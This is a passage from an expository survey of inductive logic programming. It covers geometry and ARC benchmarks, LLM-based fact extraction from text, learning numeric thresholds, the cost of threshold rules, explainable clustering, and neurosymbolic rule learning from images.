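Geometry is a clean test of whether symbolic form is enough, because its terms are exact and the correct rules are known. In *GeoILP*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2025) built 835 tasks with one target predicate each and 207 with several, using problems that range from textbook exercises to mathematical olympiads. They applied known geometric rules to each problem's premises until no new conclusions appeared. The conclusions about a chosen predicate became the positive examples, and the premises that led to them became the background knowledge. The learner has to recover rules that connect the two.

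One of the rules concerns a point O and a line segment AB with midpoint M. If OM is perpendicular to AB, then O is equally far from A and B:

```
cong(O, A, O, B) :- midp(M, A, B), perp(O, M, A, B).
```

Here `cong` means that two segments have the same length. The rule is as readable as the one for `grandparent`, and the facts are already in the vocabulary the rule needs. Yet the two systems Chen and colleagues ran failed even on the easiest tasks, which need at most 20 rules, each with at most two conditions. Popper searched for a day without returning a hypothesis. Difflog, which combines logical rules with numerical optimisation, ran out of memory on a machine with 500 gigabytes.

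The number of possible rules is a large part of the reason. The predicate `parent` has two arguments, so with 12 variables there are 12² = 144 ways to fill them. The predicate for equal angles has eight arguments, which gives 12⁸, or about 430 million. Many of these are equivalent, since swapping the two angles doesn't change the meaning, but a learner benefits from this only if it can detect the duplicates. 96% of the single-target tasks also require predicate invention, and most involve predicates that are defined in terms of each other.

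The claim that no existing method can solve GeoILP needs some qualification. Chen and colleagues ruled out several other systems without running them, because those systems could not handle predicates with so many arguments or needed templates from an expert. They also deliberately gave Popper loose settings, allowing 12 variables at every level of difficulty. Popper might well do better if an expert tightened the settings for each task, but that would bring back the hand-written guidance that the dataset is meant to avoid.

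The coloured grids of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI, show a different limit. Some of these puzzles can be solved by very short programs over cell facts, such as Hocquette and Cropper's three-line solution. But each puzzle uses a new idea, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or filling an enclosed area, and the cell facts don't record which groups of cells form an object. Someone has to supply the right concepts or the learner has to invent them, as with lines in Connect Four.

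General-purpose language models, which are large neural networks, now do best on these puzzles and score above 90% on the first version of the benchmark. They can do so without producing a rule that a person can check. Symbolic data therefore do not guarantee that symbolic learners will be more accurate, but a user who wants a readable program still has a reason to use ILP where it works.

### Text as a middle case

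Text consists of symbols, but usually not the ones a rule learner needs. "Sam moved to the bathroom" and "Sam is in the bathroom now" share most of their words, yet the first describes an action and the second a state. People used to convert text into symbolic facts by hand or build a specialised parser for each subject. Language models can now attempt this conversion for almost any text, but their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text.

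They do best on short, simple stories. Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, used the language model Llama 3.3 to turn each sentence into a fact, such as `go_to(sam, bathroom)`, and to propose which predicates the rules could contain. ILASP then learned rules from questions that the system had answered wrongly. Suppose Daniel goes to the kitchen and then the bedroom, and the system answers that he is in the kitchen. ILASP must then find rules that produce "bedroom" and not "kitchen", so it has to learn that a person who goes to a new place is no longer in the old one.

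The test was bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about artificial stories. The system solved 15 types with perfect accuracy and no human help. It solved counting after the researchers added a definition of the number of items a person carries, and it reached 97.8% on relative positions after they simplified the learning task. It did not solve the other three, even though the language model had produced usable facts for all 20. One had too many candidate rules to list. The remaining two depended on several facts the stories never state, such as that someone who receives a gift then owns it.

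bAbI stories use a tiny vocabulary, with four people, six places and three objects in each type of task. Alviano, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Guided Data Extraction with Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models*, tested descriptions of four kinds of logic puzzle, mixed together. They scored the extracted facts with F1, a measure that falls when facts are missing and when there are extra ones. Asking three open models for every predicate that might appear gave scores between 0.44 and 0.63, and none of the models extracted a single text perfectly.

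The researchers then added logical checks. The system first identifies the type of puzzle and asks the model only about predicates that belong to it, so the model can't add boxes to a puzzle that has none. This raised F1 to between 0.84 and 0.96, but the best model still extracted only 55.5% of the texts without an error. The second figure is lower because small error rates add up over a whole text. If each of 20 facts in a text has a 97% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only about 54% of the time.

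Specialist language causes other mistakes. *Plant Memory* (2026) compared a language model with hand-written rules on 399 maintenance orders for industrial equipment. The model identified the type of failure correctly in 55.4% of cases and the rules in 88.9%. The model often recorded real wear failures as planned work because the orders were labelled "preventive". When the researchers let the model overrule the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the data. However, the orders were synthetic and the comparison used one model and one prompt, so the rules might lose some of their advantage on the messier language of a real factory.

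Language models can make mistakes even when copying facts out of a document. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used one to extract the passages in which criminal courts set out what happened. General instructions were not reliable enough, so the researchers wrote a detailed prompt based on the typical structure of the judgments. The model still occasionally made up text, particularly around unusual legal terms, so they added a step that matches its output to the original.

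Converting whole statements into logic is harder still when the sentences are complex. *FOL-Proof* (2026) reports that small language models' translations matched the reference answer 66.1% to 73.6% of the time on three standard test sets, but only 23.1% of the time on a harder one. Five of the mismatches were legitimate alternative readings of the sentence rather than errors, which shows that some texts do not determine a single set of facts.

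*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) divides errors into invented statements, omissions and mistranslations, and also looks for rules that have lost a condition. Some errors replace one predicate with a similar one, and these are easy to miss because the result looks reasonable. The researchers used another language model to find errors, and when they checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found that it had missed an error in six. According to *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), missing and superfluous facts are also the main problem when models describe images, and they seriously damaged the rules learned from those descriptions.

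A single missing or wrong fact can do that. Suppose a language model reads a description of the family from the first section and overlooks that Dora is Emil's parent. The correct rule for `grandparent` no longer produces the positive example `grandparent(bob, emil)`, and neither does any of the other four candidates. Or suppose the text says that Ann and Frank are Bob's parents, and the model wrongly adds that Ann is Frank's parent. The correct rule now makes Ann a grandparent of Bob, which is a negative example, so a strict learner rejects the rule. Tolerating errors in the examples may not help, because the error is in the background knowledge.

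Logical checks catch some of these errors. In an example Alviano and colleagues use to explain their method, a text describes a layer of a graph as having three nodes but names only two. A rule that compares the stated size with the number of named nodes produces a warning, and the system can ask the user about the missing node. But such a check finds only contradictions, so it misses a node that the model puts in the wrong layer if the totals still agree.

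Another option is to have people review the doubtful cases. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules about who may see or change which data. One possible error is naming too broad a resource, such as a whole patient record when the sentence mentions only one item in it. A combination of fixed checks and a language model sent 73 of 714 sentences to human reviewers and caught 24 of the 31 known errors. Adding a second language model as a judge reduced the number of missed errors from seven to four. Each of those four is a well-formed rule, so someone who reads the finished policy without the original sentence has no reason to question it.

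## What happens when the data are continuous numbers?

The radiologist's report in the previous section contained the fact `diameter_mm(n1, 9)`. An ILP system without arithmetic treats 9 as a name, like `ann`, and 9.1 as an unrelated name. If doctors referred patients with nodules of 9 mm and 12 mm, the system can write a rule for each size, but neither rule covers a nodule of 10 mm. To generalise, it has to compare numbers, and a person or an algorithm has to choose the cut-off.

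### Fixed bins and learned thresholds

The simplest solution is to sort the numbers into bins before learning. A person might call nodules under 6 mm `small`, those from 6 to 15 mm `medium` and the rest `large`. The rules then look like any other ILP rules. However, binning puts nodules of 5.9 and 6.1 mm in different categories and treats nodules of 6.1 and 14.9 mm as identical. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes this loss of information as unavoidable.

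Cropper and Dumančić give an example from drug design. An ILP system learned a rule for when one drug is more active than another. One condition in the rule is that part of a molecule has a flexibility above 6. The system was given "flexibility above 6" as a single ready-made predicate, so a person, not the system, had chosen the cut-off.

A program can also choose the bins. *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (2024) lists several methods, including one that groups nearby values and one that picks the bins that leave the least uncertainty about the answer. Automatic cut-offs are often awkward to read. *BoolXLLM* (2026) gives `age > 36.33` as a typical example and uses a language model to suggest rounder ones, such as `age > 35`, based on the variables' names and units. Rounder cut-offs are easier to remember but don't necessarily divide the data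 better.

Bins chosen in advance are usually chosen for each variable separately. If the learner chooses the threshold while it builds the rule, the threshold can depend on the rule's other conditions. For example, the best threshold for a nodule's diameter might be lower for smokers than for non-smokers.

Systems that learn by gradient descent, the method of small numerical adjustments used for neural networks, need an extra step. A hard threshold jumps straight from 0 to 1, so moving it slightly usually changes nothing and gives the learner no guidance. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) replaces the jump with a smooth curve during training:

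f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − b)/τ))

Here b is the threshold, s sets the direction and steepness of the curve, and a smaller τ makes the curve sharper. With b = 0.5, s = 1 and τ = 0.1, an input of 0.6 gives 0.73, and moving b changes this value a little. After training, the system puts the hard threshold back, so the same input gives 1. *Neural Rule Lists* presents a method that also uses gradients to learn the thresholds, conditions and order of the rules together.

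### Passing the numbers to a solver

Many ILP systems build a rule from a single positive example, so the rule can only contain numbers that appear in that example. Aleph can instead leave a number blank and calculate it later from all the examples, but it fills in each blank separately. It therefore struggles to learn that a value must lie between two limits, because the right lower limit may depend on the upper one.

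*Relational Program Synthesis with Numerical Reasoning* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2023) presents NumSynth, an extension of Popper that finds such numbers together. Popper's search first proposes a rule with blanks for the numbers, and then a solver looks for values that fit all the examples. The solver is a standard program that takes logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy them or reports that none exist.

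Suppose the positive examples are lists of length 2 and 0, the negative examples are lists of length 6 and 5, and the proposed rule is

```
f(A) :- length(A, B), leq(B, N).
```

The predicate `leq` means "less than or equal to", and N is the blank. The positive examples require 2 ≤ N and 0 ≤ N. The negative examples require that 6 ≤ N and 5 ≤ N both be false. Any N with 2 ≤ N < 5 satisfies all four constraints, and the solver might return 3. If no value had worked, NumSynth would have ruled out related rules and tried a different one.

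The same method can find several numbers in one rule. In a task based on drug molecules, one target rule requires a zinc site and a hydrogen acceptor (an atom that can form a hydrogen bond) to be between 2.22 and 4.18 units apart. This rule combines a relation between parts of a molecule with a numerical range.

On the task of learning an interval, NumSynth reached 99% accuracy, compared with 69% for Aleph and 70% for MagicPopper, an earlier system by the same researchers. Its accuracy across all 13 tasks was between 92% and 99%. Aleph did slightly better on one task, with 99% against NumSynth's 96%, but Hocquette and Cropper caution that the comparison with Aleph is only indicative because the two systems restrict their rules differently.

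NumSynth makes some mistakes because it accepts any numbers that fit the training examples. If the true limit in the list example were 4, N = 3 would fit them all and still misclassify lists of length 4. The system also can't handle mislabelled examples, and the solver's task grows with the number of examples. It supports only linear arithmetic, so it can add variables and multiply them by constants, but it can't multiply two variables together and therefore can't express the equation of a circle.

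Two later systems address some of these limits. *An Inductive Logic Programming Approach for Feature-Range Discovery* (Cyrus, Varghese and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2024) introduces NumLog, which looks for ranges of values. If the positive examples have the values 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 and the negative ones have 4 and 5, NumLog starts with two groups, 1 to 3 and 6 to 7. It then extends each range part of the way towards the nearest negative values and merges groups that are similar enough. On a breast cancer dataset with 200 training examples, NumLog needed 1.8 rules on average, against 6.4 for NumSynth and 10.4 for Aleph.

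One of its rules classifies a case as cancer if the roughness of the cell nuclei is within 0.03544 of 0.09048 and their largest area is below about 1,032. The second condition looks backwards, because malignant tumours in this dataset generally have larger nuclei than benign ones. The labels may have been swapped. Either way, one practical benefit of a readable rule is that a doctor could notice the problem.

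In *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming*, Upreti and Belle (2025) connected a different ILP system, PyGol, to the solver that NumSynth uses. The combination can learn curved boundaries and comparisons between two variables. It reached 91% accuracy at identifying points inside a circle and 94% at judging whether one point lies to the left of another. It was less accurate than NumSynth on simpler tasks, such as learning intervals (91% against 100%). It solved two three-dimensional tasks on which NumSynth ran out of time, but with only 78% and 81% accuracy. Upreti and Belle call their system "highly limited", partly because a person still has to specify the possible forms of the rules.

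### What it costs to approximate a sloping line

A condition such as `diameter > 8` is easy to understand. The difficulty starts when the answer depends on several numbers together. Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1, and a case is positive if x + y exceeds 1. On a square with x along the bottom and y up the side, the positive cases fill the triangle above the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right.

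If the learner can only use rules of the form "x is above a and y is above b", each rule covers a rectangle that reaches the top right corner of the square. Several of these rectangles together have a staircase-shaped boundary, and the errors are the small triangles between the staircase and the diagonal.

An even staircase divides the x-axis into n equal parts. With n = 2, the rules are "x is above 0 and y is above 1/2" and "x is above 1/2 and y is above 0". In general, rule i requires x to be above (i − 1)/n and y to be above 1 − i/n. These rules cover every positive case, but they also wrongly cover n triangles below the diagonal. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/n and an area of 1/(2n²), so together they make up 1/(2n) of the square. If cases are spread evenly over the square, an error of 1% takes 50 rules.

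The rules can do better if the staircase crosses the diagonal, so that some triangles lie above it and others below. With n rules, the staircase then creates 2n + 1 triangles, whose widths add up to 1. A triangle of width g has an area of g²/2. For a fixed total width, the sum of the squares is smallest when all the widths are equal, so each should be 1/(2n + 1). The total error is then

(2n + 1) × ½ × 1/(2n + 1)² = 1/(4n + 2).

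This is the best that n rules of this form can do. The best single rule is "x is above 1/3 and y is above 1/3", which misclassifies a sixth of the square.

| Number of rules | Error of the even staircase | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 5% | 2.4% |
| 25 | 2% | 0.98% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.50% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.25% |

So 1% error takes at least 25 rules, and halving the error takes about twice as many. The 25 rules would also be misleading to read. Each one looks like a separate finding about x and y, and nothing in them mentions that the sum is what matters. A language with addition needs just one rule, with no error:

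```
positive(X, Y) :- add(X, Y, S), gt(S, 1).
```

Here `gt` means "greater than". NumSynth can learn very similar rules. One of its tasks required a rule that combines a multiplication, an addition and a comparison to express 3x + y ≤ 6.

### How the cost grows with more variables

The same approach works for a function with a numerical output, such as the dose of a drug. We divide the input space into small cells and write one rule for each, such as "if x is between 0.25 and 0.375 and y is between 0.5 and 0.625, the output is 0.4". The number of rules depends on how quickly the function changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs.

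Suppose there are d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and we divide each into m equal parts. This gives mᵈ cells. The point in a cell furthest from its centre is a corner, at a distance of √d/(2m). If each rule gives the function's value at the centre of its cell, the error is therefore at most L√d/(2m). To keep the error within ε, it is enough to choose m = L√d/(2ε), which gives

(L√d / 2ε)ᵈ cells.

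We round m up because it has to be a whole number. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

| Inputs (d) | Parts per input (m) | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion |

These cell counts are always sufficient, but many functions need far fewer cells. If the output depends on only one of the ten inputs, five rules are enough.

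Neural networks are often said to avoid this problem because of the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a well-known version of it in 1989. Let f be any continuous function on the cube of inputs between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive number. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer whose output is within ε of f(x) for every x in the cube. The output of such a network has the form

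c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ),

where σ is a fixed S-shaped curve, such as the smooth threshold above. Each of the n units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies the curve. The output is a weighted sum of the results.

The theorem doesn't limit how many units the network may need or guarantee that training will find the right weights. Threshold rules can also approximate any continuous function on the cube if they divide it into small enough cells. The difference between rules and networks must therefore lie in the size of the model and how easy it is to learn.

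For arbitrary functions, the size of a network must also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten inputs, each divided into four parts, give 4¹⁰, or about a million, cells. A function can have a bump in the middle of every cell, pointing either up or down, and each bump can be 0.125 high without breaking the limit L = 1. The direction of each bump is independent of the others. A model with an error of at most 0.1 has to get every direction right, so it needs at least a million bits of storage, whether it consists of rules or weights.

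Networks have the advantage on functions with more structure. A single unit can compute a weighted sum of ten inputs and compare it with a threshold, whereas a grid would need a huge number of cells to do the same. More generally, Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that for a broad class of functions, the average squared error of a network with n units falls at least as fast as 1/n, however many inputs there are. The bound also depends on how much the function oscillates, which can itself grow with the number of inputs. But the result helps explain why networks can work well on problems where a grid of cells would be impractical.

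### Counting rules and points

Much of this cost comes from the language of the rules, and it can appear even without continuous numbers. Suppose a doctor diagnoses an illness when a patient has at least 8 of 15 symptoms. A plain rule can only list symptoms that must be present or absent. Consider a patient with exactly eight symptoms. The rule that covers this patient must require all eight, because otherwise it would also cover someone with only seven of them. Every combination of eight symptoms therefore needs its own rule, and there are

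15! / (8! × 7!) = 6,435

such combinations. Predicate invention helps a lot here. If the learner invents predicates such as "at least three of the first five symptoms" and builds each one from the previous ones, 120 rules are enough. In answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can count, one rule does it:

```
ill(P) :- patient(P), #count{S : has(P, S)} >= 8.
```

Counting also helps with continuous numbers. Suppose ten inputs each range from 0 to 1, and a case is positive if their sum exceeds 5. Nine thresholds on each input, at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, give 90 conditions. If we classify a case as positive when at least 45 of them hold, we misclassify only about 3.5% of cases spread evenly over the input space. By the same argument as for the symptoms, we would need about 432 million plain rules over these thresholds to make the same decisions.

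A natural extension is to give some conditions more points than others. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) found that these weights matter more than most other parts of the design of rule learners trained by gradient descent. Random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every published learner of this kind that they tested.

The FLARE system adds up points from short rules and softens the thresholds, so a value can belong partly to two groups. In an example based on census data, a 27-year-old counts as "young" to a degree of 0.92 and as a "young adult" to a degree of 0.08. The rule "age is young" is worth 1.13 points towards a prediction of low income, so it contributes 1.13 × 0.92, or about 1.04 points. The system learns both the points and the boundaries of the age groups.

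On 42 standard datasets, FLARE achieved an average F1 score of 77.7, while the best of seven other rule learners scored 70.0. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, scored about one point higher than FLARE. FLARE's best version can contain as many as 960 rules, far more than anyone could follow at once. A smaller version with 33 rules on average scored 74.0. The researchers did not test whether people understand either version. A sum of many partly true rules is also a different kind of explanation from a short proof, because a reader has to weigh all the contributions, including those that point the other way, to find out why a case was positive.

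### Formulas as a readable alternative

If the output is a number, a short formula may be easier to read than any set of rules. Symbolic regression searches for such formulas. The user chooses the building blocks, such as addition, multiplication, powers and sines, and the program looks for a combination that fits the data. Many programs start with random formulas, keep the ones that fit best, alter and combine them, and repeat the process. They usually penalise long formulas to keep the result readable.

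Planetary orbits are a good example. If we measure distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance, Mars is at 1.524 and takes 1.88 years to orbit, and Jupiter is at 5.203 and takes 11.86 years. A symbolic regression program could find Kepler's third law, T = a^1.5, where a is the distance and T the orbital period in years. Threshold rules could fit the same data with a separate period for each range of distances. But the formula also predicts a period of about 165 years for Neptune, at a distance of 30.07, while rules based on planets no further out than Jupiter can't make a useful prediction there.

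In 2020, Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark tested this approach on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Their program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100, compared with 71 for the earlier software they tried. The conditions were favourable because the data came from exact equations with known short forms, whereas there may be no short formula for the risk that a nodule is malignant.

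Different formulas can also fit the same data. Between 0 and 0.5, sin(x) and x − x³/6 never differ by more than 0.0003, so even slight measurement noise would hide the difference. But at x = 3, the first is 0.14 and the second is −1.5. A reader can fully understand both formulas and still not know from those measurements which one is right.

As with the predicates in ILP, the user's choice of building blocks limits what the program can find. For example, a program that can only use powers cannot find a sine function.

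### Describing clusters with thresholds

For the staircase, we could calculate what we lose by using thresholds because we knew the correct boundary. Researchers have proved more general results about clustering, in which a program divides unlabelled data into k groups of similar points. Each group has a centre, and a clustering is better when the points are closer to their centres. To measure this, the k-medians method adds up the distances (here, the sum of the differences in each variable), and the k-means method adds up the squared straight-line distances.

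Clusters found by k-means or k-medians can have sloping boundaries that depend on every variable. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) proposed describing them with a threshold tree instead. Each branching point compares one variable with one number, and k − 1 comparisons divide the data into k groups. A person can explain why any point belongs to its group by listing a few comparisons. The *price of explainability* is the worst-case ratio, over all datasets, of the best threshold tree's objective value to that of the best unrestricted clustering.

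A survey with ten yes-or-no questions shows where this drawback comes from. Ten people answer no to every question except one, and ten others answer yes to every question except one. Within each group, everyone has a different exception. The natural clustering has two groups, with "no to everything" and "yes to everything" as the centres. Each person differs from their centre on one answer, so there are 20 differences in total.

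A threshold tree with two groups can use only one question. Any question puts one person from each group in the wrong one. Each then differs from their new centre on nine answers instead of one, which raises the total number of differences to 36, or 1.8 times as many. With more questions and more people, the ratio approaches 2. A rule that counts the yes answers would separate the groups perfectly.

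For k-medians, *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) proved that the price is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)).

The guarantee is 2 for two groups, as in the survey, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. It grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, and known lower bounds match it. A simple method called Random Thresholds achieves this guarantee on average. It starts from the centres of an ordinary clustering and makes random cuts until each centre is in a separate group.

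Squared distances make the price of explainability much higher, because they penalise a few badly placed points more heavily. The 2020 work showed that the price for k-means grows no faster than k². The 2023 work reduced this upper bound to the order of k ln ln k. The lower bound is of the order of k, so the two are close, because ln ln k grows extremely slowly.

Finding the best tree for a particular dataset is also hard. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tree whose cost is less than about ln k times that of the best tree, for either method. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* showed that labelling the points with an ordinary clustering and then training a standard decision tree on the labels can produce arbitrarily bad results.

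These bounds describe the worst case, and real data may be much easier. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) studied data in which each group is scattered around a centre and extreme values are rare. When the groups are far enough apart relative to this scatter, a clustering with a simple description has a k-medians error close to that of the best unrestricted clustering (a ratio near 1), even with many groups.

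When the data are continuous numbers, a tree can approximate a sloping boundary between groups with a series of steps, or it can use more complex splits that follow the slope. According to *SpEx* (2025), some extended kinds of tree can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but the result is arguably harder to explain.

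## Can rules be learned from images?

Before a rule learner can use an image, something has to carry out g, the step from pixels to facts. Researchers can train a perception network beforehand to supply the facts. They can also train the network while learning the rules, using only the final answers as labels. A third approach uses vision-language models, large neural networks that accept both images and text. All three approaches have produced short, readable rules, though mostly from pictures much simpler than a photograph.

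### Facts from a network trained beforehand

αILP, which Hikaru Shindo and colleagues presented in 2023, learns rules about scenes with several objects. A trained perception module finds the objects and estimates properties such as colour and shape, and a converter turns these estimates into facts. The system then generates candidate rules and uses gradient descent to give more weight to those that separate the positive scenes from the negative ones.

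Someone has to teach the perception module those colours and shapes first. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, call this "label leakage", because the learner receives symbols that it should have found in the images. This matters less to a user who just wants a readable rule about cars and bridges, since good detectors for common objects already exist. Detection errors are a bigger problem for that user.

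Aleph and Popper typically fail to find the correct program when their facts come from an object detector, even a state-of-the-art one, according to *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (Hillerström and Burghouts, 2024). Both need facts that are true or false, but a detector returns a location and a confidence value, such as 0.7 for "vehicle". The user therefore has to choose a cut-off, and in practice any cut-off will admit some false detections or discard some correct ones.

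Hillerström and Burghouts built Propper, an extension of Popper that keeps the probabilities. It searches for rules as Popper does but tests them differently. Suppose Propper is looking for satellite images of a vehicle on a bridge, and it generates this rule:

```
match(A) :- has_object(A, B), vehicle(B),
            has_object(A, C), bridge(C), is_on(B, C).
```

In one image, the detector gives one object a 0.7 probability of being a vehicle and another a 0.9 probability of being a bridge. A calculation based on their positions gives 0.8 for `is_on`. Propper multiplies the three numbers, so the image matches the rule with a probability of about 0.5. If the vehicle's probability had been 0.45, Popper with a cut-off of 0.5 would have discarded the vehicle and missed the image, while Propper would still have given the image a probability of 0.32.

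If an image can satisfy a program in several ways, Propper adds up their probabilities, capping the total at 1. It then compares the result with the image's label. In one version, the penalty for a positive image with probability p is −log p, so it is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. Longer rules tend to produce lower probabilities because they multiply more numbers, so an extra condition is only worthwhile if it excludes enough negative images. Propper also tolerates some failures. In the satellite tests, it ruled out more general versions of a rule only if the rule wrongly matched more than 15% of the negative images.

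The satellite images were difficult because some contained more than 100 small objects, and the negative images also included vehicles and bridges, so a learner had to find the relation between them. Propper learned from as few as eight positive and eight negative images. On the hardest set, which included wrong detections and wrong labels, the scores of basic Popper and a graph neural network fell to zero. Propper did best, although its performance also dropped as the detections got worse. With only 11 positive test images, a few mistakes could change the scores considerably.

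### How perception errors combine

Small errors add up when facts are extracted from images, just as they do with text. Suppose an answer depends on ten facts about an image, and the network gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

| Reliability of each fact | All 3 right | All 10 right | All 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|
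| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

For all ten facts to be right 98% of the time, each would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

Errors in reading images are often not independent, because fog or poor lighting can affect every object at once. All ten facts would be right 98% of the time if their errors always occurred together, and 80% of the time if no two errors ever occurred in the same image. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the worst case.

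A wrong fact doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. If an image contains three vehicles on a bridge, a rule that checks for a vehicle on a bridge will still match when the detector misses two of them. But rules that check whether something exists anywhere in an image are vulnerable to false detections. If an image has 50 objects and the detector has an independent 2% chance of mislabeling each one as a bridge, there is a 64% chance of at least one false bridge.

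### Learning perception and rules together

Training a detector usually requires people to label many objects. Joint learning is meant to avoid this by using only the final answer for each example as a label. In the digit task from the first section, the learner receives three images and the number 6, but no labels for the individual digits and no instruction to add them.

Dai and Muggleton call their method Abductive Meta-Interpretive Learning, or Meta_Abd. Abduction means inferring facts that would explain an observation. The system alternates between choosing facts and training the network on them:

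1. The network, which starts out untrained, gives each image a probability of showing each digit from 0 to 9.
2. The rule learner proposes a program, such as one that adds up a list.
3. The system works out which digits would produce the label under that program. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of three digits, 28 add up to 6.
4. It scores each pairing of a program with a combination of digits. The score is the network's probability for those digits multiplied by a number that favours short programs. A program twice as long gets a quarter of the starting score.
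5. It keeps the best pairing and trains the network as if those digits were the correct labels. Then it repeats the process with the improved network.

The arithmetic can correct the network's predictions. If the network classifies the first two images as 2 and 3 with fairly high confidence, the third must be 1 for the total to be 6, even if the network's confidence on that image is low. The 1 can then serve as a training label for the third image, which nobody has labelled.

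The system receives quite a lot of information in advance. It knows that each image shows one of ten digits. It also has metarules, predicates for handling lists, and predicates for addition, multiplication and equality. The program it has to find for sums is short:

```
f(A, B) :- eq(A, B).
f(A, B) :- add(A, C), f(C, B).
```

Here `add` replaces the first two numbers in a list with their sum. The second rule repeats this until one number is left, and the first rule compares that number with the answer.

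Dai and Muggleton trained the system on 3,000 sequences of two to five handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. In the sum task, the network learned to recognise 95.3% of single digits. Because the program works for lists of any length, they could also test it on sequences of 100 digits, where its answers were off by 6.6 on average. A standard recurrent network was off by about 450, roughly the average total.

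The alternation can also get stuck. If the system chooses the wrong digits early, it trains the network on them, which makes it more likely to choose them again. Dai and Muggleton found that this happened more often with sums than with products, because more combinations fit each answer. For example, 28 combinations of three digits add to 6, but only nine multiply to 6. Training the network first on one labelled image of each digit raised its accuracy in the sum task to 98.1%.

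In another test, the system learned to sort from examples that each consisted of five images and their correct order. The network had to learn a relation between two images without being told whether it meant "greater than" or "less than". The rule learner used fewer than 20 sorted examples to learn what it means for a list to be sorted, and then learned to try different orders until it found a sorted one. The system ordered 92% of five-image sequences correctly, compared with 88% for NeuralSort, a neural network designed for sorting. Trying different orders is a very inefficient way to sort, but Dai and Muggleton chose it to make the comparison fair.

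### Training on every possible explanation

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) presents NSIL, a system that reduces the risk of getting stuck by not committing to a single explanation. Suppose a pair of images is labelled 3 and the current program adds the two digits. The digits could be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. NSIL trains the network to increase the total probability of these four pairs. Other examples help the network tell the digits apart. If two images add up to 0, for instance, both must show a zero.

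The current program may be wrong, so NSIL also has to determine when to change it. After each round of training, it measures how often the whole system gets each label wrong and how confident the network is about the digits. It turns these measurements into weighted examples for an ILP system, such as ILASP.

Cunnington and colleagues illustrate this with a program that predicts the label 3 correctly only 5% of the time. The program would produce 3 from the pairs (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 3). For images with this label, the network reads 1 and 2 with 75% confidence. NSIL therefore gives a weight of 75 to an example in which 1 and 2 should produce 3, and a weight of about 32 to each of two examples in which the other pairs should not. ILASP then searches for a short program that keeps the total weight of violated examples as low as possible.

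On the same sum task, NSIL's network recognised 98.4% of digits without any labelled images, and its average error on sequences of 100 digits was 4.0. Like Meta_Abd, NSIL received the list of possible digits and the relations it could use in rules.

NSIL can also learn programs with exceptions and choices, which Meta_Abd cannot. One test used the hitting set problem, in which the system must decide whether some group of at most two numbers includes a member of every given set. For {1}, {1, 3} and {4}, the group {1, 4} works. The researchers replaced the numbers with images and gave NSIL only yes-or-no answers, although they told it which images belonged to which set. NSIL learned the correct rules from about 1,500 examples. The learned program can list all the groups that work, even though it was shown none in training. On the yes-or-no question, NSIL was also more accurate than the purely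 neural systems in the comparison, including concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the answer.

The choice of vocabulary still strongly affects how long learning takes. In an arithmetic task, NSIL took about eight minutes to learn the correct rules when it had five relations and operations to choose from. When the researchers added subtraction, multiplication, division and eight predicates such as "plus eight", it found the same rules but took 16 hours. Even when the final answers are correct, the network may have attached the wrong symbols to the images.

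### The Apperception Engine

The systems described so far learn from examples with answers. The Apperception Engine instead receives a sequence of observations and searches for rules that explain how they change. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of the original version on rhythms, simple tunes and other sequences. That version needed sensor readings that someone had already turned into facts.

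In *Making sense of raw input*, Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) give an example with two sensors that can be on or off. Each sensor repeats the pattern on, on, off, but they start at different points and some of the readings are missing. The engine can explain the sequence by inventing three hidden states. Each sensor cycles through the states in order, and is on in the first two and off in the third. These rules also fill in the missing readings and predict future ones.

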